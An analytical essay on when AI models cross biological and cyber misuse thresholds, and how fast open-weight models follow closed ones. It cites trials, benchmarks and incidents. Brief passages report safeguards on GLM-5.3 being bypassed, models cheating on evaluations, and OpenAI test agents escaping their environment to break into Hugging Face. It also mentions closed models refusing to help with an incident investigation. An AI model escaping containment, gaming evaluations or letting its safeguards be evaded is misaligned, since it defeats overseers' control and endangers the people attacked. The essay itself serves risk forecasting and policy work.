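A trial can measure uplift without showing how much uplift is too much. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, developed a way to connect the two at GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance. The calculation covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic:

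expected deaths per year = people able to make the virus × share who try × share not stopped × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti's threshold has two conditions. A randomised trial must find that a model enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts must judge that models help produce satisfactory attack plans. The table shows how crossing the threshold changes the number of attempts. The last column is the product of the other three.

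| Group | People | Able to make the virus | Would try each year, per million able | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

The total rises from 0.017 attempts a year to 0.19, or from one every 59 years to one every five. Some attackers would be detected. About a fifth of the attacks that went ahead would become epidemics, each killing about 2.5 million people. The yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The published medians don't equal the product of the central estimates because Righetti ran simulations that drew each factor from a range.

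Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, the amount OpenAI uses to define severe harm. The 90% range for deaths after the threshold is wide, from about 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and includes the 100,000 that Greenblatt guessed for open-weight release. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000.

Much of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that graduates who can make a virus become twice as likely to try, which no laboratory trial can check. Without this assumption, their attempts would rise to 0.066 a year instead of 0.132.

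As a rough exercise, a forecaster can put the 2025 trial's result into this calculation. If models multiply everyone's ability by 1.42 and nothing else changes, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to about 2,800. The ends of the trial's interval give 1,500 and 5,200 deaths a year. By this estimate, an open-weight model of mid-2025 quality is well below the threshold.

That conclusion depends on treating uplift as a multiple. Righetti estimates that 1% of graduates could make an influenza-like virus unaided, and multiplying that by 2.62 gives 2.6%, far below 11%. But the trial's interval allows completion to rise from 6.6% to 17%, a gain of almost 11 percentage points. If the gain in points were the same for the harder virus, the 10-point threshold would be just within the interval. The multiple seems the safer guide, since novices who barely manage an easy task with help are unlikely to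 gain as many points on a hard one.

### Different thresholds, different dates

If a trial result defines the threshold, nobody yet knows whether or when closed models crossed it. Other definitions give a date, but it is often early.

If the threshold is beating most experts on the VCT, closed models crossed it in April 2025, when o3 outscored 94% of virologists in their own specialities. They crossed the stricter threshold of beating every expert tested in early 2026. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to do so, followed by a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0%. The best score had risen by about 8 points in a year, so setting the threshold 5 points too high or too low would move the date by about seven months.

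Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a critique for Epoch AI, argue that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of real work. For example, one widely used test has models find errors inserted into published protocols, although an attacker could read the correct version. They rate the VCT as considerably more informative because it targets practical problems. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46% when its developers replaced an older set of biology tasks with more realistic versions.

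A benchmark score therefore gives the earliest date at which models could have crossed the threshold. There was little reason before April 2025 to think that models could coach a novice through virology, but after that it was an open question.

Company thresholds also tend to give early dates, for a different reason. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. Nine months later, Hong and colleagues reported no significant gain in a trial that included Opus 4. A model can therefore meet a "cannot rule out" standard well before anyone has shown that it helps, though this does not mean Anthropic's precaution was a mistake.

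Outsiders also have trouble checking how companies apply these standards. Ho and Berg point out that one of Anthropic's limits for Opus 4 was a fivefold improvement on an internet-only score of 25%. That would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. They still think Anthropic's decision was largely justified, given how little anyone could rule out.

Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help create known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help create novel ones. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, though it already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower one. Test results for OpenAI's latest model are similar. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but finds no clear jump in biology. Turner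 (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic experts who found the model weak at combining known ideas into new threats.

The table adds a lag of four to eight months to each closed crossing.

| Threshold | First closed model | Open-weight crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Beats 94% of experts on the VCT | o3, April 2025 | August to December 2025 |
| Developer cannot rule out help with known weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
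| Beats every expert tested on the VCT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | summer or autumn 2026 |
| Enables 10% more graduates to make a virus, in a trial | none shown | 2026 at the earliest |
| Helps create novel weapons | none by November 2026 | spring 2027 at the earliest |

The fourth row assumes that mid-2025 models fell short of the threshold, as the trial suggests. The 2026 models could already have crossed it, because they give better advice and the trial did not test them. Tests without human participants do not settle the question either. OpenAI had an outside company measure how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, but Turner quotes its admission that it has no "indicative threshold" yet for what result would be concerning.

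The evidence above concerns novices or graduates without specialist training. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that this is the wrong group to watch, because models will help experts reach a dangerous level first. Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview provide some support for this. Biologists with doctorates who planned catastrophic scenarios scored 0.64 with AI models and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully viable.

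Righetti's figures suggest that if models doubled the share of doctoral biologists able to make a virus and helped nobody else, attempts would rise from 0.017 to 0.026 a year. Attempts would rise far more if models also helped graduates, because there are so many more of them. Models would probably cross the threshold for helping experts first, but trials with experts are harder to run because recruitment is more difficult and it is less clear what counts as success when the task is to design something new.

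## What attack tests and incidents say about the threshold in cyber

A harm threshold is easier to test in cyber than in biology because evaluators can build their own network, tell a model to take it over, and check whether it did. Hong and colleagues needed 153 participants and eight weeks in a laboratory for their study of virus-making. UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results for Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot AI released the model.

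Testing a model on a practice network shows directly whether it can act on what it knows. The remaining doubt is how closely that network resembles the ones attackers target.

### The Last Ones

UK AISI's 32-step attack takes place on a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections. Specialists built it with a chain of weaknesses that leads from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. It works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens.

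Most real networks would be harder to attack than the test network in The Last Ones. Nobody monitors the test network, and a model faces no consequences for setting off alarms. The network's designers also built in a route to the end. A model may therefore finish The Last Ones well before it could take over a company with good security.

The token limit has the opposite effect. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and expects that it would have gone further with a larger token budget. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so many attackers could afford to keep going.

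### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On UK AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%.

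Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics pointed to similar results from another company's model to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' capabilities. For a forecaster, these results make the date when closed models crossed the threshold more certain, because two companies' models reached this level in the same month.

Kimi K3 finished the network in July, in 1 of 10 runs. In April, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. In July, UK AISI and CAISI used the same words, with the same condition, for Kimi K3, and ranked Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier.

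The two judgements are compatible because the frontier had moved. In April, a model that finished even one run was at the frontier. By July, four publicly released closed models had done so, and the most capable ones finished 6 and 7 runs out of 10.

If that description of small, weakly defended systems is the harm threshold, closed models crossed it on 7 April. Open-weight models crossed it when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, which it had planned to do by 27 July. The lag at this threshold was therefore about 111 days, just under the 4 to 7 months that UK AISI had estimated for cyber.

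One finished run is weak evidence of when a model crossed the threshold, though. A model that finishes 10% of its runs on average has a 35% chance of failing ten in a row, which would delay the recorded crossing until a later release. A model that finishes only 3% of its runs on average has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, which would make the crossing look early.

The finished runs also don't show that Mythos Preview was better than Kimi K3. If the two were equally good and finished four of twenty runs between them, a split of three to one or wider would happen 58% of the time. The average number of steps is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better, because it uses all the runs.

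### The same results under other thresholds

By average steps completed, Kimi K3 is closest to an older model, Opus 4.6, which came out in February, between five and six months earlier. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But a model that always stalls at step 17 never takes over the network, so the average is a good threshold only for an attacker who can benefit from a half-finished attack or continue from where the model stops.

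An attacker might instead need the model to succeed most of the time. Closed models reached that level quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second practice network that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower.

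ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a narrower skill. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores how far the model gets in exploiting each. The milestones run from triggering the flaw, through growing control of the program, to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 reached the last milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

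That difference is too large to be luck. A model that succeeded on 7% of such flaws would have about a 5% chance of scoring zero out of 41, so Kimi K3's true rate is probably below 7%, against roughly 49% for the leaders. Kimi K3 had not crossed the threshold for someone who needs it to write complete exploits for software like Chrome, even though it had just taken over a whole practice network.

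### Later open-weight models

GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored above 50% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop attack code to be more than double its predecessor's. According to coverage of a post by Lambert on Interconnects, in a direct comparison GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

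Z.ai achieved this solely by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with comparable data, skill and computing could have started the same work then. GLM-5.2's score of 24.4% therefore greatly understated what an attacker with a developer's resources could have made from those weights. GLM-5.3 also costs less to host than Kimi K3, even though it is better at writing exploits, because it has about a quarter as many parameters (753 billion against 2.8 trillion).

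Tests of long attacks by the security company Irregular show a similar sequence. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 then produced the first verified solution by an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had often got through the early stages but never finished. Kimi K3 had no verified success on FrontierCyber, a harder set in which models must find new flaws in real targets.

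By late October, Irregular had also tested GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Completing a scenario at least once is a low bar, for the same reason that finishing one run of The Last Ones is.

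In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes as cheating. In July, UK AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model exploits a weakness in the test itself and evaluators count that as a successful attack, the estimated date for crossing the threshold will be too early. But breaking the rules isn't always a sign of weakness, because a shortcut that also exists in real networks would be just as useful to an attacker.

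Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, has probably crossed the threshold for finishing The Last Ones in most runs. UK AISI found it about as good as Mythos 5 on newer and better-protected networks. Mythos 5 improved modestly on Mythos Preview, which in May was already finishing 6 in 10 runs of The Last Ones. GLM-5.3 may have crossed the threshold earlier, but UK AISI's blog had listed no test of it by late October.

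| Threshold | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Averages 16 steps on The Last Ones | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
| Finishes The Last Ones at least once in ten runs | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
| Scores 50% on ExploitBench | by April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | August 2026 (GLM-5.3) |
| Finishes The Last Ones in most runs | May 2026 (newer Mythos Preview) | probably by November 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
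| Runs any code on about half of ExploitBench's flaws | by July 2026 (leading US models) | unknown |

The dates for closed models reflect what the models could do with their safeguards off, which is how UK AISI and CAISI tested them in July. The public versions have safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, and never worked on the protected Claude models. For an attacker without special access, the open-weight dates are therefore closer than the closed-model dates to when the capability became usable.

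### How often the attack has to work

Raising the required success rate from one run in ten to more than half delays the date when closed models cross the threshold by about five weeks, from 7 April to mid-May. It delays the date for open-weight models by up to about three months, from late July to early November. Whether a forecaster should use the earlier or later dates depends on what happens to an attacker whose attempt fails.

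On The Last Ones, nothing happens. Suppose instead that after each failed run, the defenders have a probability c of noticing and shutting the attacker out for good. If each run succeeds with probability p and the attacker keeps trying, then

chance of eventually succeeding = p / (p + c(1 − p))

| Success rate per run | Defenders never notice | They notice 10% of failures | They notice half of failures |
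|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (like Kimi K3) | 100% | 53% | 18% |
| 30% (like Mythos Preview in April) | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| 70% (like the best models in July) | 100% | 96% | 82% |

Where nobody is watching, an unreliable model only costs more time and money. Where the defenders notice half of all failures, the best models of July are more than four times as likely to get through as Kimi K3. (The formula assumes that all runs are equally likely to succeed. If a model fails because it lacks one necessary skill, trying again will not help.)

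An attacker who doesn't care which company is hit can also spread failed attempts across many companies. With a 10% success rate, attacking 100 small companies once each would produce ten break-ins on average, even if every company noticed every failure. Kimi K3's July result is already enough for a criminal gang working this way, provided the companies are as poorly defended as the practice network and the gang can get initial access. A group that wants to get into one particular hospital or ministry needs a more reliable model, so the November date is the better guide for that kind of attack.

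### A test on real software

In Epoch AI's Firefox study, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that users had not yet received into attacks for about $1,000 each. The study is less artificial than a test on a practice network because its target was a product with 200 million users.

Ament and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only information that was public when that version came out. An attack counted as successful if visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

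Six successes out of six do not show that the true success rate is close to 100%. If the versions were independent tests, a rate as low as 61% would still produce six successes about one time in twenty. The versions were not fully independent, since the attacks on the most recent ones also relied on a flaw that Mozilla has since fixed.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes in a similar experiment by Anthropic. That result isn't directly comparable to GLM-5.3's perfect record, because Anthropic counted fixes while Epoch AI counted versions, and an attacker needs only one usable fix per version. If a version came with five fixes and each gave a 44% chance of an exploit, at least one would work about 95% of the time. The attacks also had different goals, so the two results don't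 show which model is more capable.

A rough estimate of the lag for this misuse is four to five months, the time between Mythos Preview's appearance in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. The true lag could be longer, because Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer of them, and some of those models may be older than Mythos Preview.

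Speed is part of the threshold, since the attacker has to finish before users receive the fix. Firefox now releases a new version every week. If fixes appear evenly through the week and each goes out in the next release, an attacker who needs 48 hours will be in time for 71% of them, and one who needs 12 hours for 93%. With a release every two days, the 48-hour attacker would always be too late, but the 12-hour attacker would still be in time for 75%. Faster updates therefore raise the threshold, though a faster model can cancel the gain. In practice, fixes often wait longer because they go through a test version first.

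The failure against Chrome shows how much a threshold can depend on the specific task. GLM-5.3 did fairly well on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, yet about $100,000 of computing produced no successful attack on the browser. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw in one component, whereas an attacker has to find a usable flaw and then get past the rest of the browser's protections. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

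### What attacks in the real world can confirm

Real attacks offer a check on all these thresholds. If attackers use open-weight models to do something the models supposedly cannot do yet, the threshold is too high. If models cross a threshold and no harm appears, the threshold may be too low, although attackers may also be slow to adopt the models or good at hiding their use.

Early signs in 2026 showed more interest among attackers than success. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that in June, days after GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found was not very good, and that attackers' skill at using AI had not caught up with their ambitions. This is consistent with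 a threshold that depends on the attacker as well as the model.

In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. This doesn't establish that the attacker used an open-weight model, because an agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

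On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. How reassuring this is depends on how often investigators publicly name the model used in an attack. Suppose attackers had used GLM-5.3 in five serious attacks by then. If investigators name the model in 5% of cases, there would be about a 77% chance that none of the five had been publicly attributed to it. If they name it half the time, that chance would be only about 3%, so the lack of attributions would be strong evidence against there having been that many attacks.

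By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

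The British description fits the threshold for attacks on small and weakly defended systems, which Kimi K3 crossed in July. It gives little support to the idea that attackers already relied on open-weight models to write new exploits for well-protected software. A forecaster who had set the cyber threshold at parity with Mythos 5 would have expected no significant harm from open-weight models before November, but the rise began two months earlier.

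That forecaster could reply that the rise came from resold access to closed models. The published account does not rule this out, because it lists both sources without a count of attacks for each. Attackers with resold access could have acted even if no developer had ever published weights. The FBI's phrase "AI-enabled" is broader still, and a campaign that targets a power company does not necessarily breach its systems.

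Better counting would not fully solve the problem, because attacks with closed models leave logs with the provider and attacks with privately run models do not. Suppose there are 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If investigators identify the model in 30% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public record would show 30 attacks with closed models and 2 with open-weight ones.

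Even when investigators find traces of a model, the attacker may not have used it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after American closed models refused to help.

It is also hard to tell the models apart by timing. GLM-5.2 came out in June, Kimi K3's weights were due in late July, and GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. If attackers take two weeks to three months to start using a new model, a rise that began in September could have followed any of the three.

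Harm can also rise without any model crossing a new skill threshold. "Faster, cheaper and more persistent" describes more attempts rather than a better chance of success at each. In the earlier invented case based on Murray and colleagues' formula, groups that each made four attempts a year did $20 million of damage in total. If cheap models let each group make 12 attempts, the total reaches the regulator's limit of $60 million with no change in the success rate. A forecaster watching only for a model that can finish harder attacks would miss this increase.

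## Whether past lags predict the next crossing

Adding a past lag to the date of a closed model's breakthrough assumes that the new capability will spread about as fast as earlier ones did, but past lags have varied a lot. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

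SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a leading company made a discovery and jumped ahead. Other developers then worked out what it had done and closed the gap.

Lambert expects the best open-weight models to fall further behind overall, and in Interconnects he called it a mistake to treat the gap as fixed. He often hears the opposite prediction, noting in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that a new open-weight model comes out every four to six months and people say the gap has never been smaller.

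### When a closed model jumps above the trend

Mythos Preview is the clearest recent test of whether past lags repeat. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found the model about 7 months ahead of the linear trend in scores since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. UK AISI was referring to these jumps when it warned that its measured lag was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat them.

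How long open-weight models take to match a sudden jump by a closed model depends on whether their developers can copy what produced it. Suppose closed and open-weight models both gain 2 points a month on an invented scale, with open-weight models six months behind. In month 0, the trend would put the best closed model at 100 and the best open-weight model at 88. Instead, a closed developer releases a model that scores 114, seven months ahead of trend. Open-weight models need 13 months to reach 114 if they stay on their own trend, but only the usual six if their developers can copy whatever produced the jump.

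Most cases will be somewhere in between. If L is the usual lag, J is the size of the jump in months, and c is the share of the jump that followers can copy, then

wait = L + (1 − c) × J

Copying half the jump gives a wait of 9.5 months.

For Mythos Preview, J is about 7 months, and UK AISI puts L at 4 to 7 months. An open-weight match would be due between March and June 2027 if followers could copy none of the jump, or between August and November 2026 if they could copy all of it.

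The earlier range was right, at least for some skills. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in a direct comparison. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. Even if the jump was only 3 months, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, followers on their own trend would not have caught up before November. Barry's cyber index result is less decisive, because the closed models that GLM-5.3 matched there date from a period that spans Mythos Preview's release.

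Forecasts of general capability may have made the same error. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, July 2026) extended the trend of Chinese models on Epoch AI's general index and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, with a 90% range starting on 28 December 2026. The trend for Moonshot AI's models alone reached that score sooner, with a range starting on 7 November. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and by Raschka's measure that model was already level with Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to a model that scored about the same as Mythos Preview. Raschka used a different index, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too slow.

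A jump can also be confined to one skill. Epoch AI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them. Companies reported far more flaws after getting access, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use for the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program whose maintainers had already been using other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. For an attacker who needs help only with finding flaws, J may be close to zero.

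### What decides how much followers can copy

Earlier jumps in capability suggest that trailing developers copy new methods faster than they match the leaders' spending. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4, which owed much of its lead to scale, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview, whose lead came from a new way of training models to reason, after about four months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that developing R1 took about a tenth as much computing as developing o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

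GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos Preview has 10 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many. Mythos Preview's jump in capability at first seemed to come from scale, but the exploit-building part of it evidently didn't require a model of that size. Nobody outside Anthropic could have been sure of this in April, when a forecast would have been most useful.

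### Whether followers can afford to keep up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways developers with a tenth of the computing might make up the difference.

Trailing developers could invent better methods, but Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably innovate faster. Inventing methods requires many experiments, which take up most of the computing at AI companies, and the richest companies can also pay researchers more. Scarce resources do push trailing developers to be efficient, however, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known innovations.

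Trailing developers could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their models. Even a trailing developer that knew everything about a new model on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own.

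The third way is distillation, which Epoch AI thinks helps most. It guesses that training on a leader's outputs cuts the computing a follower needs by several times, though probably not by ten. It says the savings can be much larger for a developer who wants only a narrow set of skills. This matters here because many misuses need only a narrow set.

A tenfold disadvantage doesn't mean that followers fall further behind each year. Let R be the ratio of the leaders' computing to the followers', E the factor by which followers alone can reduce what they need, and G the yearly growth in effective computing, which is computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If capability depends only on effective computing, then

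lag = 12 × log(R/E) / log(G) months

With an invented growth rate of tenfold a year:

| Leaders' advantage in computing (R) | Followers' saving (E) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | none | 12 months |
| 10 times | 4 times | 4.8 months |
| 20 times | 4 times | 8.4 months |
| 10 times | 2 times | 8.4 months |
| 10 times | 8 times | 1.2 months |

The lag stays constant as long as R, E and G do. Either doubling the leaders' advantage or halving what followers save by distillation lengthens it by 3.6 months. The last row, which could represent a narrow skill, gives a lag shorter than a typical training run, so in practice the training time would determine the lag.

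Epoch AI thought in April that R could grow over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Leading companies can also make more use of the best models to speed up their research. But Chinese developers can rent computing abroad or use smuggled chips, and China may eventually make competitive chips itself.

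### Private data and training environments

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects a wider gap for reasons that have more to do with data, arguing that closed developers are moving from coding into fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where much less of the useful data is public. They also pay very large sums for training environments, simulated workspaces where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. Followers buy the same environments later at a steep discount. If that continues, the lag for a given skill depends partly on how long its environments stay expensive.

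*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them, along with some of the reward signals. A separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempts.

This works well for hacking because a computer can check whether an exploit works. It works less well for growing cells or producing a virus, where someone has to try the advice in a laboratory and wait for the result. Fast copying of hacking skills is therefore weak evidence that followers would copy a jump in practical biology skills equally fast.

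So far, Lambert's prediction has not come true on the general index that Raschka used, where Kimi K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest lags of any major open-weight release. But Lambert expects open-weight models to keep up on the skills that popular benchmarks test, and to struggle with specialised work that few benchmarks measure. An index made of popular benchmarks can't show whether he is right about specialised work. He was also more optimistic about open-weight models in narrow areas of coding, which probably matter more to an attacker than accounting does.

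### How much distillation explains

In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have copied.

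The explanation is plausible, but the timing limits it. According to scaling01, Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, so its outputs could have affected only the last part of training. (Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Anthropic had already accused it, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling from Claude.)

GLM-5.3 suggests that open-weight developers don't depend on distillation for hacking skills, so blocking access to closed models' outputs might not keep the cyber lag long. Z.ai's model card reports that, with further training alone, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, successes within two hours rose from 29 for GLM-5.2 to 105 for GLM-5.3, compared with 181 for Claude Fable 5. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so closed models' outputs may have contributed, but reinforcement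 learning was probably the main cause of the improvement.

That kind of improvement is hard to predict from past lags. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and didn't require training a new base model. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook how much training environments matter, and points out that the methods followers use to keep up are always changing. A lag measured when followers relied mostly on one method may not apply after they switch to another.

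### Whether the lag is already growing

UK AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk since 2025, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But the 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the general lag had grown since January 2025, on both public and private tests.

The choice of tests is part of the explanation. scaling01 fitted trends to Chinese and American models on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Chinese models were about 2.9 months behind and on course to overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, they were about 6.1 months behind and not on course to catch up. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers have improved quickly at both. Cyber tests measure similar skills, so the cyber lag could really be shrinking while the general lag grows.

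The choice of tests also affects how people read individual releases. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, was not good evidence against that estimate, though Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. scaling01 noticed that Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks for the model included none on cyber or biology, and it turned out to be far behind at building exploits.

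A single model can also change a trend. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 found that Anthropic gained 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it. Z.ai gained about 16 and OpenAI about 14, so much of the apparent American acceleration came from one company and one model. Mythos Preview had no official score, so scaling01 estimated one from Anthropic's own version of the index.

Starting dates matter for the same reason. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and closed much of the gap in reasoning. If SemiAnalysis is right about cycles, a trend measured from that month starts with the gap near a low point and is likely to rise. UK AISI's result has a different limitation. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released in November 2025 and February 2026, so the shorter lag only shows how quickly followers matched models from before the April jump.

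People have read more into CAISI's charts than they show. tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* describes the American and Chinese lines on CAISI's general chart as having similar slopes. It puts GPT-4o at about 100 points in January 2024 and GPT-5.5 at about 1,250 in April 2026, a gain of 43 points a month. DeepSeek's models also gained 43 a month, from about 150 with R1 to 800 with V4 Pro. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. With that date, the American gain is 50 points a month and the gap in points is growing, though two endpoints read off a chart aren't enough to be sure. The Decoder describes CAISI's cyber chart more cautiously, saying that both lines are rising and the Chinese one has stayed below the American one throughout.

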